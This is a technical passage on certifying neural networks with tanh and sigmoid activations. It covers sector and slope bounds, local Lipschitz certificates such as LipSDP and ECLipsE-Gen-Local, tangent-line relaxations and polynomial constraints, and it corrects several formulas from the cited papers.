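Because tanh is concave for positive x and starts at 0, the line from the origin to (x, tanh(x)) becomes flatter as x grows. The ratio tanh(x)/x therefore falls from 1 near x = 0 to tanh(r)/r at x = r. The ratio is the same at −x, so the same bounds hold for negative x. The derivative 1 − tanh²(x) also falls as |x| grows, so the slope on [−r, r] lies in [1 − tanh²(r), 1].

Converting the sigmoid to tanh gives its sector centred at (0, 1/2), which is [tanh(r/2)/(2r), 1/4].

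| r | Sector of tanh | Slopes of tanh | Offset sector of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.762, 1] | [0.420, 1] | [0.231, 0.25] |
| 2 | [0.482, 1] | [0.071, 1] | [0.190, 0.25] |
| 5 | [0.200, 1] | [0.00018, 1] | [0.099, 0.25] |
| 10 | [0.100, 1] | [0.000000008, 1] | [0.050, 0.25] |

Tanh has slope 1 at the origin, so its upper bound is 1 on every interval that contains 0, however short. Only the lower bound improves, because the interval rules out saturation. For r = 1, an input of 0.1 must produce an output of at least 0.076, whereas the global sector allows 0. The zero function no longer satisfies the constraints, so a proof can use the fact that the neuron responds to its input.

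As the interval widens, the lower end of the sector falls much more slowly than the lower end of the slope bound. At r = 5, the sector's lower end is still a fifth of the full gain, while the slope bound's is almost zero. A proof that compares the neuron with its value at zero therefore keeps some of the benefit on wide intervals, but a proof that compares two arbitrary runs loses it quickly.

### Intervals on one side of zero

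If the interval excludes 0, the upper end falls as well. Let m be the smallest absolute value in the interval and M the largest. Then tanh has

sector [tanh(M)/M, tanh(m)/m] and slopes [1 − tanh²(M), 1 − tanh²(m)].

The same formulas cover intervals that contain 0 if we put m = 0 and read tanh(0)/0 as 1.

For an interval [l, h] that doesn't cross zero, Fazlyab and colleagues give the lower end of the sector as tanh(h)/h and the upper end as tanh(l)/l. This is right for positive intervals, but the two ends need swapping for negative ones, where h is closer to zero than l. On [−4, −2], the printed formula gives 0.482 as the lower end and 0.250 as the upper end. The error doesn't affect the quadratic inequality (y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0, which stays the same when the ends α and β are swapped. It does affect a program that uses the ends separately, such as one that sets a loose lower end to 0.

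The other recent source of formulas contains a more serious error. Xu and Sivaranjani give the upper slope of tanh on [l, h] as 1 − tanh²(m'), where m' is the smaller of |l| and |h|. This is correct only if the interval excludes zero. On [−1, 1] the formula gives 0.42 for both the lower and the upper slope, which would make tanh a straight line, and a certificate based on it would be invalid. Their general rule, which takes the largest slope on the interval, gives the correct value of 1. For the sigmoid they always use 1/4 as the upper slope, which is valid but misses the tighter bound available on intervals that lie to one side of zero.

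A constraint that couples two neurons must use slope bounds that hold on an interval containing both neurons' pre-activation intervals. For example, if one tanh neuron's pre-activation lies in [2, 4] and another's lies in [−4, −2], the slope is at most 0.071 on each interval, but the chord from (−2, −0.964) to (2, 0.964) has slope 0.482. The constraint for this pair therefore needs slope bounds that hold on [−4, 4].

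### Three descriptions of tanh on [2, 4]

On [2, 4], tanh rises from 0.964 to 0.999. We can describe this nearly flat piece by a sector through the origin, by a sector centred at a point on the piece, or by a slope bound. If the centre is at x = 3, the chords to x = 2 and x = 4 have slopes 0.0310 and 0.0043, and the slopes of all other chords from the centre to points on the piece lie between these values. The third column gives the outputs that each description allows at x = 3, where tanh is 0.995, and the last column gives the rise that each allows between x = 2 and x = 4.

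| Description | Bounds | Outputs allowed at x = 3 | Rise allowed from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector through the origin | [0.250, 0.482] | 0.749 to 1.446 | 0.035 to 1.428 |
| Sector centred at x = 3 | [0.0043, 0.0310] | 0.995 only | 0.009 to 0.062 |
| Slope bound | [0.0013, 0.0707] | no limit by itself | 0.003 to 0.141 |
| tanh | | 0.995 | 0.035 |

The sector through the origin misses the saturation almost entirely, because tanh(x)/x falls only like 1/x, even where the curve is practically flat. It bounds the output between a quarter and half of the input, but this gives little information about how the output changes. The other two descriptions compare two points on the flat piece and limit the gain to a few per cent.

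The centred sector is the tightest of the three, but it compares each point only with x = 3. It suits a stability proof for an equilibrium at that point, while a Lipschitz certificate needs the slope bound.

For the sigmoid, the slopes on [2, 4] lie in [0.018, 0.105]. The upper end is 42% of the sigmoid's steepest slope, compared with 7% for tanh. The sigmoid saturates half as fast as tanh, so knowing that the input lies in this interval lowers the upper bound on its slope much less.

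### Local slopes that hold for every input

Intervals normally depend on a bounded input set. Saturating activations are an exception from the second layer on. The outputs of a tanh layer lie between −1 and 1 whatever the network's input is, so a neuron in the next layer always has a pre-activation in

[b − Σ |wⱼ|, b + Σ |wⱼ|].

Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the input to a neuron in the next layer, with bias b, lies between b plus the sum of its negative weights and b plus the sum of its positive weights. Slope bounds on these intervals hold for every network input, so the resulting Lipschitz certificate is global. The same argument fails for ReLU because its outputs have no upper limit.

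Consider the function

f(x) = tanh(tanh(x) + 5).

The global bound limits the slope of each tanh to at most 1, so it certifies a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the outer neuron's pre-activation always lies between 4 and 6, where its slope is at most 1 − tanh²(4) = 0.00134. The inner slope is at most 1, so the certified constant falls to 0.00134, about 750 times smaller, with no assumption about x.

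The true Lipschitz constant is about 0.00039. With t = tanh(x), the derivative of f is (1 − t²)(1 − tanh²(t + 5)). The second factor is almost exactly 4e^(−2(t + 5)), so the maximum lies where (1 − t²)e^(−2t) is largest, at t = (1 − √5)/2 ≈ −0.618. There the inner neuron's slope is 0.618 and the outer neuron's is 0.00062. The certificate is still 3.5 times too large because it bounds the two slopes independently, combining the inner neuron's steepest slope, at t = 0, with the outer neuron's steepest slope, which requires t = −1.

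If x is also known to lie between −1 and 1, the outer interval shrinks to [4.24, 5.76] and the bound to 0.00083.

For the earlier chain σ(σ(σ(u))), the effect is small. The second neuron's input lies in [0, 1], which includes the steepest point of σ. The third neuron's input lies in [0.5, 0.731], where the slope is at most 0.235. This lowers the Lipschitz bound from the global value of 0.0156 to 0.0147, while the true constant is about 0.0134.

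These always-valid intervals reduce the upper slope only if the bias is larger in size than all the weights combined, |b| > Σ|wⱼ|. A neuron with 64 incoming weights of size 0.25 would need a bias above 16 in size. Otherwise its interval contains 0 and the upper slope stays 1. The lower slope always rises above 0, but on an interval reaching to 16 it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, too small to be useful in practice. So the method removes neurons that are saturated for every input and does little for the rest. Kuang and colleagues call the saturated neurons dead and list them among the causes of loose Lipschitz bounds.

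### From global to local Lipschitz certificates

The 2019 version of LipSDP by Fazlyab and colleagues gives all neurons the same global slope interval. It uses neither the biases nor the input set, so it doesn't account for which part of the activation curve each neuron operates on. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with one input, one output and a hidden layer of d tanh neurons in which changing only the biases moves the true Lipschitz constant between 0 and a value at least proportional to d. A certificate that doesn't use the biases must hold for every choice of them, so its bound can be much too large for some networks.

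Using intervals makes the biases matter again, because the midpoint of each interval depends on them. LipSDP is easy to adapt because the diagonal matrices A and B in the layer's constraint matrix can already hold a different slope interval for each neuron, so we fill them with the local values. Xu and Sivaranjani prove the resulting theorem for networks of any depth.

Both ends of the slope interval can matter. The function tanh(3u) − tanh(2u) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but global slope bounds can't certify anything below 3. Its slope is 3s₁ − 2s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of tanh at 3u and 2u. For |u| ≤ 0.1, s₁ is at least 0.915 and s₂ at least 0.961, so the slope of the function lies between 0.745 and 1.078. The upper bounds on s₁ and s₂ are still 1. The Lipschitz bound falls from 3 to 1.078 because the lower bound on s₂ guarantees that the second neuron's slope cancels part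 of the first's. For |u| ≤ 1, s₂ can be as low as 0.071, and the bound rises to 2.86.

Methods that assume slopes in [0, 1] can still use the local upper slope bounds if we rescale each activation to have a maximum slope of 1 on its interval, as with the sigmoid above. With this rescaling, the closed-form bounds of Syed and Hu can account for saturated neurons, although their derivation uses only the global interval. Using the local lower slope bounds requires a method that accepts nonzero lower slopes.

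Ul Abdeen and colleagues also use local slopes in training. They propagate the input bounds through the network, compute each neuron's slope interval and apply a loop transformation that maps all these intervals to [−1, 1]. They point out that earlier training methods set the lower slope to 0, which discards information about activations such as tanh. Because the slopes are computed from a bounded input set, the Lipschitz constraint certifies the network only on that set, although the paper describes it as global. The intervals also depend on the weights, so each training step can invalidate the previous slope bounds.

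### How ECLipsE-Gen-Local works

The most developed of these methods is ECLipsE-Gen-Local by Xu and Sivaranjani. It bounds the Lipschitz constant on a Euclidean ball of inputs with centre c and radius δ. It combines interval propagation with LipSDP, which are ordinarily separate computations, by using each layer's Lipschitz bounds to obtain the intervals for the next slope bounds.

The link between the layers is a positive definite matrix M, which the researchers call a messenger matrix. It summarises everything that the constraints imply about the layers so far. If Δ₀ is the change of the network's input between two runs and Δ the resulting change of the current layer's outputs, then

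ΔᵀMΔ ≤ ‖Δ₀‖².

The possible changes thus lie in an ellipsoid. At the start, Δ equals Δ₀ and M is the identity matrix. Each layer takes four steps:

1. For each neuron with a vector w of incoming weights, compute L = √(wᵀM⁻¹w). The ellipsoid implies that the neuron's pre-activation changes by at most L times the change in the input.
2. Run the network at the centre c to get the neuron's pre-activation v there. On the whole ball, the pre-activation lies in [v − δL, v + δL].
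3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that interval.
4. Choose the layer's multipliers for these slopes and compute the new M.

After the last hidden layer, the certified constant is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the output weight matrix. The argument isn't circular, because the first layer's L requires no slope bounds and each set of slopes depends only on Lipschitz bounds from earlier layers. The number of steps grows linearly with depth, and each semidefinite program involves at most two consecutive weight matrices.

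With one neuron per layer, the best multipliers give M = 1/β² after a first neuron with upper slope β and weight 1. We can then work through the method by hand for f(x) = tanh(tanh(x) + 5) on the interval [1.5, 2.5], where c = 2 and δ = 0.5. The inner neuron's slope is at most 0.1807. The outer neuron's pre-activation is 5.964 at the centre and varies from that by at most 0.5 × 0.1807 = 0.090, so it lies in [5.874, 6.054]. The outer neuron's slope there is at most 0.0000316, so the certified constant is 0.1807 × 0.0000316 = 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. The true constant on this interval is 5.4 × 10⁻⁶.

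The interval in this example extends above 6, a value the outer pre-activation can never exceed. The method computes its intervals from gains alone, while ordinary interval propagation also uses the limits of tanh and gives [5.905, 5.987] here. Both intervals are valid, so in a saturating network it makes sense to compute both and intersect them. In wide layers, the gain-based interval is often narrower because the ellipsoid retains some of the dependence between neurons.

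Xu and Sivaranjani offer three ways to choose the multipliers. The most accurate solves a small semidefinite program with one multiplier per neuron, a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest computes that single multiplier with an explicit formula. The fastest method first replaces every positive lower slope with 0. For tanh, a neuron whose interval contains 0 then has slopes [0, 1] again, so only neurons whose intervals exclude 0 benefit. For the sigmoid, with their fixed upper slope of 1/4, this method gains nothing from the intervals.

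### What the tests show

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on ReLU, leaky ReLU and the exponential linear unit (ELU). For negative inputs, leaky ReLU has a small positive slope γ, and ELU equals γ(eˣ − 1). The results are therefore direct evidence about how the intervals behave in deep networks, but only indirect evidence about tanh and the sigmoid.

The first set consisted of 20 random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, on a ball of radius 1. The most accurate local version gave a smaller bound than global LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron in 9 cases and a larger one in 11. For 15 layers of 10 neurons, it gave 35.0, compared with 8.3 for LipSDP. Narrower slope ranges can't worsen the best possible certificate, but the local method sets its multipliers layer by layer without revising them, while LipSDP optimizes them all together. Both bounds are valid on the ball,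 so a user who computes both can use the smaller.

The second set contained 20 ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. In 12 networks the local bound was below 0.01, and in the other 8 it was between 55 and 37,259. This split is plausible because narrow intervals give small gains, which give narrow intervals in the next layer, and wide intervals have the opposite effect. For the network with 60 layers of 120 neurons, the local bound was 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, while LipSDP, which the researchers had to apply to ten-layer pieces of the network, gave 360.

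The ELU results call for caution because the paper's formula gives γ as the lower slope on negative intervals, where the actual slope is γeˣ, which is smaller. A program that used this formula could produce invalid bounds. The researchers' code probably doesn't use it. With the usual choice γ = 1, the printed formula would treat the network as linear and give the same bound on every ball, but their bounds for an ELU classifier change with the radius.

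For the largest ELU networks, with 70 layers of 120 neurons, the most accurate version took 24 minutes, the version with one multiplier per layer took 6 minutes, and the explicit formula took 3.4 seconds. Split LipSDP took 27 minutes with three parallel workers.

The third test varied the radius of the ball for three Leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer. The table gives the bounds of the most accurate version.

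| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

No Lipschitz bound can be smaller than the norm of the gradient at the centre, so the bounds on the smallest balls are essentially exact. For 30 and 60 layers, the bound falls sharply between the radii 1/5 and 1/25, by a factor of about 9 million for 30 layers. Leaky ReLU changes slope only at zero, so once no interval contains zero, the network is linear on the ball and the slope bounds have no slack. For tanh, the slack instead shrinks gradually, in proportion to the width of the intervals, because the slope changes by at most 0.77 per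 unit of pre-activation.

The explicit formula didn't collapse in this way. For 60 layers, its bound on the smallest ball was still 5.7 × 10¹³.

### Certifying a classifier with a local bound

A classifier assigns a score to each label and chooses the highest. If the top score leads by a margin m and L is a Lipschitz bound for the scores, the label can't change within a distance m/(√2·L) of the input. When L holds only on a ball of radius ε around the input, the guaranteed distance is the smaller of m/(√2·L) and ε. Increasing ε usually also increases L, which reduces m/(√2·L), so one computes the bound for several radii and takes the largest guaranteed distance.

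Xu and Sivaranjani did this for networks that recognise handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. If we assume a margin of 1, their bounds for one image and a conventionally trained network are as follows.

| Radius ε | Local bound L | m/(√2·L) | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 1/32 | 57.3 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| 1/64 | 43.0 | 0.0165 | 0.0156 |
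| 1/128 | 28.6 | 0.0248 | 0.0078 |

The best choice, ε = 1/64, certifies a distance 1.7 times as large as the widest ball does. The researchers also trained a second network to have small gradients, and on it they report an average certified distance 6.14 times as large as the one from the product of the weight matrices' norms. That product is the crudest global bound, so the comparison overstates what local information alone contributes.

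### When the intervals stop helping

At radius 1/2, the bounds in the digit test were about 78.71 for every image, which suggests that the intervals were already too wide to distinguish the images. Kuang and colleagues note more generally that bound propagation "becomes uninformative when the domain is large". In a tanh network, the always-valid intervals limit how wide the intervals can get, but most neurons' intervals become too wide to be useful well before they reach that limit.

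Depth has the same effect as a large input set. An example is a tanh network in which every neuron has 64 incoming weights of size 0.25 and no bias. If the first layer's outputs lie within ±0.1, interval propagation gives ±1.6 for the second layer's pre-activations, where the slopes are in [0.15, 1]. In the third layer the interval is ±14.7 and the slope range is effectively [0, 1]. Starting with ±0.01 delays this by one layer, with intervals of ±0.16, ±2.5 and ±15.8 in layers two to four. Each layer can multiply the half-width by 16, so the input set has to shrink exponentially with depth to keep the slope bounds useful.

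The gain-based intervals of ECLipsE-Gen-Local grow more slowly because, for a single neuron of this kind, the Euclidean norm of the weights is 2, while the sum of their absolute values is 16. Growth by a factor of 2 per layer is still exponential, and its effect appears in the measured bounds for 30 and 60 layers at radius 1.

We can narrow the intervals by splitting the input set and certifying each part separately. This works well with few inputs, but the aircraft controller has 27 measurements, and halving the range of each one produces 2²⁷ (about 134 million) boxes to certify.

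## Combining several sectors, tangent lines and polynomial constraints

When a neuron's interval is too wide for local slopes to help, and splitting the inputs takes too much computation, we can still describe the curve more closely. One sector isn't enough, because tanh is convex for negative x and concave for positive x. The lines y = x and y = 0 bound the sector at the origin, but y = x touches the curve only at the origin, and the gap between y = 0 and the curve approaches 1 as x grows. Around x = 2, both lines are about 1 away from the curve.

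Moving a sector's centre onto one arm of the curve improves the fit there and worsens it on the other arm. However, the curve lies in the intersection of all valid sectors, and different sectors can give the tightest bound at different inputs. Each sector also fixes the output exactly at its own centre, where its two lines cross.

### A sector centred at x = 2

The point of tanh at x = 2 is (2, 0.964). To find the sector centred there, we need the smallest and largest slopes of the chords from this point to the rest of the curve. Chords to distant points become arbitrarily flat in both directions, so the lower end is 0. The steepest chord must be tangent to the curve at its other end, since otherwise moving that end slightly would make it steeper. The touching point x therefore satisfies

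(0.964 − tanh x) / (2 − x) = 1 − tanh²x.

The solution is x ≈ −0.77, where the slope is 0.5816. The sector is about [0, 0.58], and as a quadratic constraint it reads

(y − 0.964)(0.964 + 0.5816(x − 2) − y) ≥ 0.

It holds for every x, up to the rounding of 0.964. A program has to round the upper slope up, because with 0.58 a small part of the curve near x = −0.77 would lie beyond the line.

The identity function satisfies all the global constraints centred at the origin but violates this sector, which allows only y = 0.964 at x = 2.

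The upper slope falls as the centre moves outwards:

| Centre | Upper end of the sector (rounded up) | Steepest chord touches the curve at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8163 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.5816 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.4393 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.2958 | −1.22 |

The sigmoid's centres and touching points are twice those of tanh, and its slopes are a quarter as large. For example, its sector centred at x = 4 is [0, 0.1454].

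A single sector of this kind can be enough to prove stability. The loop x⁺ = 3 + 2 tanh(x) has its equilibrium just below 5, and the global slope bound couldn't prove that its states converge. Let v and w be the signed deviations of the state and the neuron's output from their equilibrium values. The sector centred at the equilibrium gives |w| ≤ 0.2958|v|, so the state's distance from equilibrium at the next step, 2|w|, is at most 0.592|v|. That distance therefore shrinks by at least 40% at each step from any starting state, and the proof needs no interval bound.

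### Sectors at −2, 0 and 2

The table shows which outputs the sectors permit at several pre-activations. The last column but one adds the range constraint y² ≤ 1.

| x | Sector at 0 only | Sectors at −2, 0 and 2 | Three sectors and range | tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.092 to 0.490 | 0.092 to 0.490 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.382 to 0.781 | 0.382 to 0.781 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.964 only | 0.964 only | 0.964 |
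| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0.964 to 1.546 | 0.964 to 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 0.964 to 2.709 | 0.964 to 1 | 0.9999 |

At x = 1, the upper limit comes from the sector centred at −2. Its steeper line touches the curve at x = 0.77 and is still close to it at x = 1. For x between −1 and 1, the S-procedure certifies y ≤ 1 using the sector at the origin, and y ≤ 0.781 using the sector at −2, with a multiplier of 0.573 on the sector and 0.291 on 1 − x² ≥ 0. The true maximum of y is 0.762.

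The three sectors do not limit the output at large x. The straight line y = 0.482x passes through all three centres and its slope lies within all three sectors, so it satisfies them. It also satisfies the slope, pair and oddness constraints. A proof that a neuron's output stays bounded for all inputs therefore needs the range constraint. Adding that constraint narrows the permitted outputs beyond x = 2 to a band 0.036 wide.

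Fazlyab and colleagues recommend this approach in their verification paper. They note that ReLU lies exactly on the boundary of its sector, while the other common activations don't lie on the boundary of any sector, and they illustrate the approach with a figure of tanh enclosed by three sectors. The paper's experiments all use ReLU, so they don't measure how much the extra sectors improve a certificate.

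### Placing two sectors on an interval

In their 2021 paper *Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Optimisation*, Newton and Papachristodoulou introduced a rule for placing two sectors on a sigmoid or tanh neuron whose pre-activation lies in a known interval. They restate it in the journal version of their paper on sparse polynomial optimisation. The user picks a number m > 0, and the right-hand sector has its centre on the curve at x = m. Its steeper line is the tangent described above, which they find numerically, and its flatter line runs from the centre to the point on the curve at the upper end of the interval. The left-hand sector is built the same way, using −m and the lower end.

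For tanh on [−4, 4] with m = 1, the flatter line has slope 0.079 and the steeper one 0.816. The next table compares the two sectors with the single local sector at the origin, [0.250, 1]. Both columns include the output limits ±0.9993.

| x | One sector | Two sectors | tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.500 | 0.353 to 0.463 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.250 to 0.999 | 0.762 only | 0.762 |
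| 2 | 0.500 to 0.999 | 0.841 to 0.999 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.749 to 0.999 | 0.920 to 0.999 | 0.995 |

The two sectors are no longer exact at the origin, but they bound the function considerably more tightly where it bends. The benefit depends on the interval being wide, as Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) also note in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*. On the narrow interval [−1, 1], the single sector already confines the output at x = 0.5 to between 0.381 and 0.5.

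The rule is safe on symmetric intervals but can fail on asymmetric ones. For tanh on [−10, 2] with centre m = 1, the chord from the centre to the upper end of the interval has slope 0.202, but the chord to the lower end has slope 0.160. A sector with lower slope 0.202 excludes the true output at x = −10, so a certificate based on it would be invalid. Using the smaller of the two chord slopes fixes this, because the chord's slope rises to a single peak and then falls as its other end moves from left to right, so the slope is smallest at one end of the interval.

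### Tests on sigmoid and tanh networks

Each extra sector adds one multiplier per neuron but doesn't enlarge the matrix in the semidefinite program. For the 384-neuron tanh network of Khalife and colleagues, two sectors per neuron would mean 768 multipliers, while coupling all pairs of neurons takes 73,536. Another reason Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the pair constraints is that those between distant layers would prevent the large matrix condition from splitting into smaller ones. A sector constraint involves only two neighbouring layers, because it relates a neuron's output to its own pre-activation, which depends only on the previous layer. The condition can therefore be split into one for each pair of neighbouring layers.

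The method also generalises the S-procedure by allowing polynomial multipliers instead of constant ones. Each multiplier must be a sum of squares so that it is never negative. Raising the degree of the multipliers can tighten the best certificate and never loosens it, but it makes the optimisation problem larger.

The journal version compares the method with two verifiers based on linear bounds. DeepPoly encloses each activation between two fixed lines. α-β-CROWN optimises the lines and can split the problem into cases. All networks had random weights, two inputs and two outputs. The experiments ran on a four-core computer with 16 GB of memory.

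| Network | Sectors, constant multipliers | Sectors, quadratic multipliers | α-β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | 71.0 s | too expensive | 38.9 s | 0.05 s |
| Tanh, 12 layers of 5 | 2.0 s | 462 s | 208 s | 0.2 s |

On both networks, the sector method gave tighter output sets than the two competitors. The paper plots these sets but gives no numerical bounds. In a separate running-time test with 100 layers, α-β-CROWN took more than 1,000 seconds for sigmoid and tanh networks with only one neuron per layer, and the sector method scaled better.

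The 2022 preprint of the same paper includes a larger sigmoid network, with ten layers of 50 neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou compare the bounds for this network only with interval propagation, which they describe as very conservative, and the network's true outputs shrink almost to a single point. Neither version compares two sectors with one on the same network, so the tests don't show what the second sector adds.

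Random weights can also limit the benefit of a second sector. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, observe that normally distributed weights tend to produce sigmoid neurons that are always on or always off. Such a neuron stays on one flat part of the curve, where a second sector adds little.

### Straight lines instead of sectors

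Linear bound propagation needs only one line above the curve and one below it on the interval. On intervals with l ≥ 0, tanh is concave, so any tangent lies above the curve and the chord between the end points lies below it. On intervals with h ≤ 0, the roles are reversed. If the interval contains 0, a tangent at a positive point can serve as the upper line, provided it also lies above the curve at the left end.

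The lines can also enter a semidefinite program. If the curve lies below a line U(x) and above a line L(x), then

(U(x) − y)(y − L(x)) ≥ 0

is a quadratic constraint on that interval. A sector has the same form, except that its lines cross at a point of the curve and swap roles there. This swap allows a sector to hold for all x. A single line that stays above tanh for every x must be horizontal, so with unbounded pre-activations the linear method keeps nothing except the output range.

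Lines take much less computation on bounded intervals. Given two lines per neuron, a verifier substitutes them backwards from the output to the input and obtains an explicit bound without calling a solver. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, this bound equals the optimum of the corresponding linear program. They state that the running time is quadratic in the number of layers, because the verifier repeats the substitution to compute each layer's pre-activation bounds.

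The choice of lines matters. Minimising the area between them, as many methods do, gives a good enclosure of one neuron but not necessarily the best bound on the network's output. Chevalier and colleagues therefore adjust the lines during verification. For the sigmoid, a tangent with slope α touches the curve at

x = ± arcosh(1/(2α) − 1),

with the plus sign for upper lines and the minus sign for lower ones. The line's intercept is then σ(x) − αx. With α = 0.1, for example, the upper line touches at x = 2.06 and has the equation y = 0.1x + 0.681. Each line thus depends on one number, and gradient steps can search over the slopes of all neurons together.

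The permitted slopes depend on the interval. On [−4, 4], the flattest useful upper line is the tangent at x = 4, with slope 0.018. The steepest starts at the curve's left end and touches the curve at x = 1.54, with slope 0.145, and is the same tangent that bounds the sigmoid's sector centred at −4. If the interval is so far left that the tangent at its upper end would cut through the curve, the chord is the only sensible upper line. The paper's printed test for this case compares pre-activations when it should compare outputs. Since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, the test never selects the chord, and a program that followed it could use invalid bounds.

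All the permitted lines together bound the smallest convex region that contains the curve on the interval, so no other set of linear bounds on a single neuron can be tighter.

### What tighter lines gain

Chevalier and colleagues named their method α-sig and tested it on random sigmoid networks with four hidden layers, using inputs between −1 and 1. They ran it for 300 steps and compared it with 300 steps of α-CROWN, the version of the verifier above that optimises lines without splitting into cases.

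On all 20 networks with large random weights and 50 to 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig's bounds were 0.09% to 1.26% better than α-CROWN's. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, they ranged from 33% worse to 28% better. In a second set of tests with progressively smaller weights, they were up to 32% worse on the smallest networks. The researchers attribute these losses to α-sig's pre-activation intervals, which came from plain interval propagation and were looser than α-CROWN's. Good intervals could therefore matter far more in small networks than the best possible lines did in the larger ones.

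The gain in speed was larger. On the smallest networks, α-sig took 0.10 seconds and α-CROWN took 37.4 seconds. On the largest, α-sig took 10 seconds and α-CROWN took 83 seconds.

Kern and colleagues extend adjustable lines to almost any activation. For a chosen slope s, they compute the smallest valid intercept of an upper line as the maximum of φ(x) − sx over the interval. For tanh, this maximum lies at an end of the interval or at one of the points ±artanh √(1 − s), where the curve has slope s. Every slope therefore gives a valid line, with no separate test for when to use the chord. The paper prints arctan instead of artanh. With s = 1/2 on an interval such as [0, 2], arctan would give an intercept of 0.240 instead of 0.266, and the line would cut through the curve.

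For activations without such a formula, the method first encloses the curve between piecewise linear functions, then adjusts the slopes against those functions. It verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier verifiers. That is the best result across a range of activations, many without hand-made relaxations, so it provides little evidence about tanh. For tanh, the researchers report better starting lines than the hand-made ones in α-CROWN.

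Verifying some properties also requires bounds on the activation's derivative. For example, a control barrier function is a function of a system's state that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and verifying it involves its gradient. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) therefore also encloses the sigmoid's derivative between lines. This bell-shaped derivative is concave between x = −1.317 and x = 1.317 and convex outside, so the same reasoning with tangents and chords applies on each part.

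### Splitting the curve into pieces

Lines fit the curve much better on short intervals, so a branch-and-bound verifier divides a neuron's interval and treats each part as a separate case. On [0, 4], the chord below tanh misses the curve by as much as 0.537. If we split the interval at 2, the largest gap is 0.283 on the left part and 0.015 on the right. Further splits can make the gap as small as we like. But splitting each of 20 neurons once produces up to 2²⁰ cases, about a million, although the verifier can discard a branch as soon as its bounds prove the claim there.

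GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this method to general nonlinear functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. According to Chevalier and colleagues, it computes good splitting points in advance. Chevalier and colleagues tested α-sig only without splitting, so their results measure the quality of the first bound, not how quickly a complete verifier would finish.

Even the best possible bounding lines treat each neuron separately. For example, if the inputs form a Euclidean ball, linear propagation first replaces the ball with the surrounding box. Chiu and colleagues prove that their semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU layer with n inputs can improve the resulting offset by a factor of up to √n. For the sum of two ReLU neurons on the unit disc, the factor is √2.

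### An exact relation between two points of tanh

All the constraints so far enclose the curve between straight lines. Tanh also satisfies an exact identity, which follows from its subtraction formula:

tanh(a − b) = (tanh a − tanh b) / (1 − tanh a · tanh b).

Multiplying by the denominator gives

tanh a − tanh b = tanh(a − b)(1 − tanh a · tanh b).

Write yₐ and y_b for the two outputs. The factor 1 − yₐy_b is positive because both outputs lie strictly between −1 and 1. For a ≠ b, the ratio tanh(a − b)/(a − b) is positive and less than 1. Dividing the identity by a − b therefore gives

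0 < (yₐ − y_b)/(a − b) < 1 − yₐy_b.

The slope limit now depends on the outputs. If both outputs lie deep in the same flat region, yₐy_b is close to 1 and the limit is close to 0. Between x = 5 and x = 6, the limit is 0.000103 and the true slope is 0.0000785. As a and b approach each other, the limit tends to 1 − y², the derivative of tanh.

This constraint also excludes the late-rising function, which the global slope and range constraints allow. The function's outputs at x = 5.5 and x = 6 are 0.5 and 1, so its slope between these points is 1, but the new constraint limits it to 0.5. The zero function still satisfies the weak form of the constraint, with ≤ in place of <. To exclude it, we must also limit the distance between a and b to r, which gives a lower slope bound of (tanh(r)/r)(1 − yₐy_b). For r = 0.1, the lower and upper bounds differ by only 0.3%.

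The sigmoid has the same property after conversion to tanh. Its chords have slopes below (yₐ + y_b)/2 − yₐy_b.

### Why the relation needs polynomial optimisation

For a > b, the slope limit becomes

yₐ − y_b ≤ (1 − yₐy_b)(a − b).

The right side contains yₐy_b·a and yₐy_b·b, which are products of three unknowns, so the inequality is cubic. If we don't know which of a and b is larger, we multiply by yₐ − y_b to get a form that holds in both cases, which raises the degree to four. A matrix acting on the vector (x, y, 1) can represent only terms up to degree two.

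Polynomial optimisation handles higher degrees by enlarging that vector. A polynomial of degree four can be proved nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares of quadratic polynomials. Searching for such a sum is again a semidefinite program, but its matrix has a row for every product of up to two variables. With the outputs of 384 neurons as variables, the number of rows grows from 385 to 74,305. Using only neighbouring layers of 64 neurons at a time reduces the number to 8,385 per block, which is still a very large semidefinite constraint. The method also loses some precision, because some nonnegative polynomials of degree four or higher are not sums of squares.

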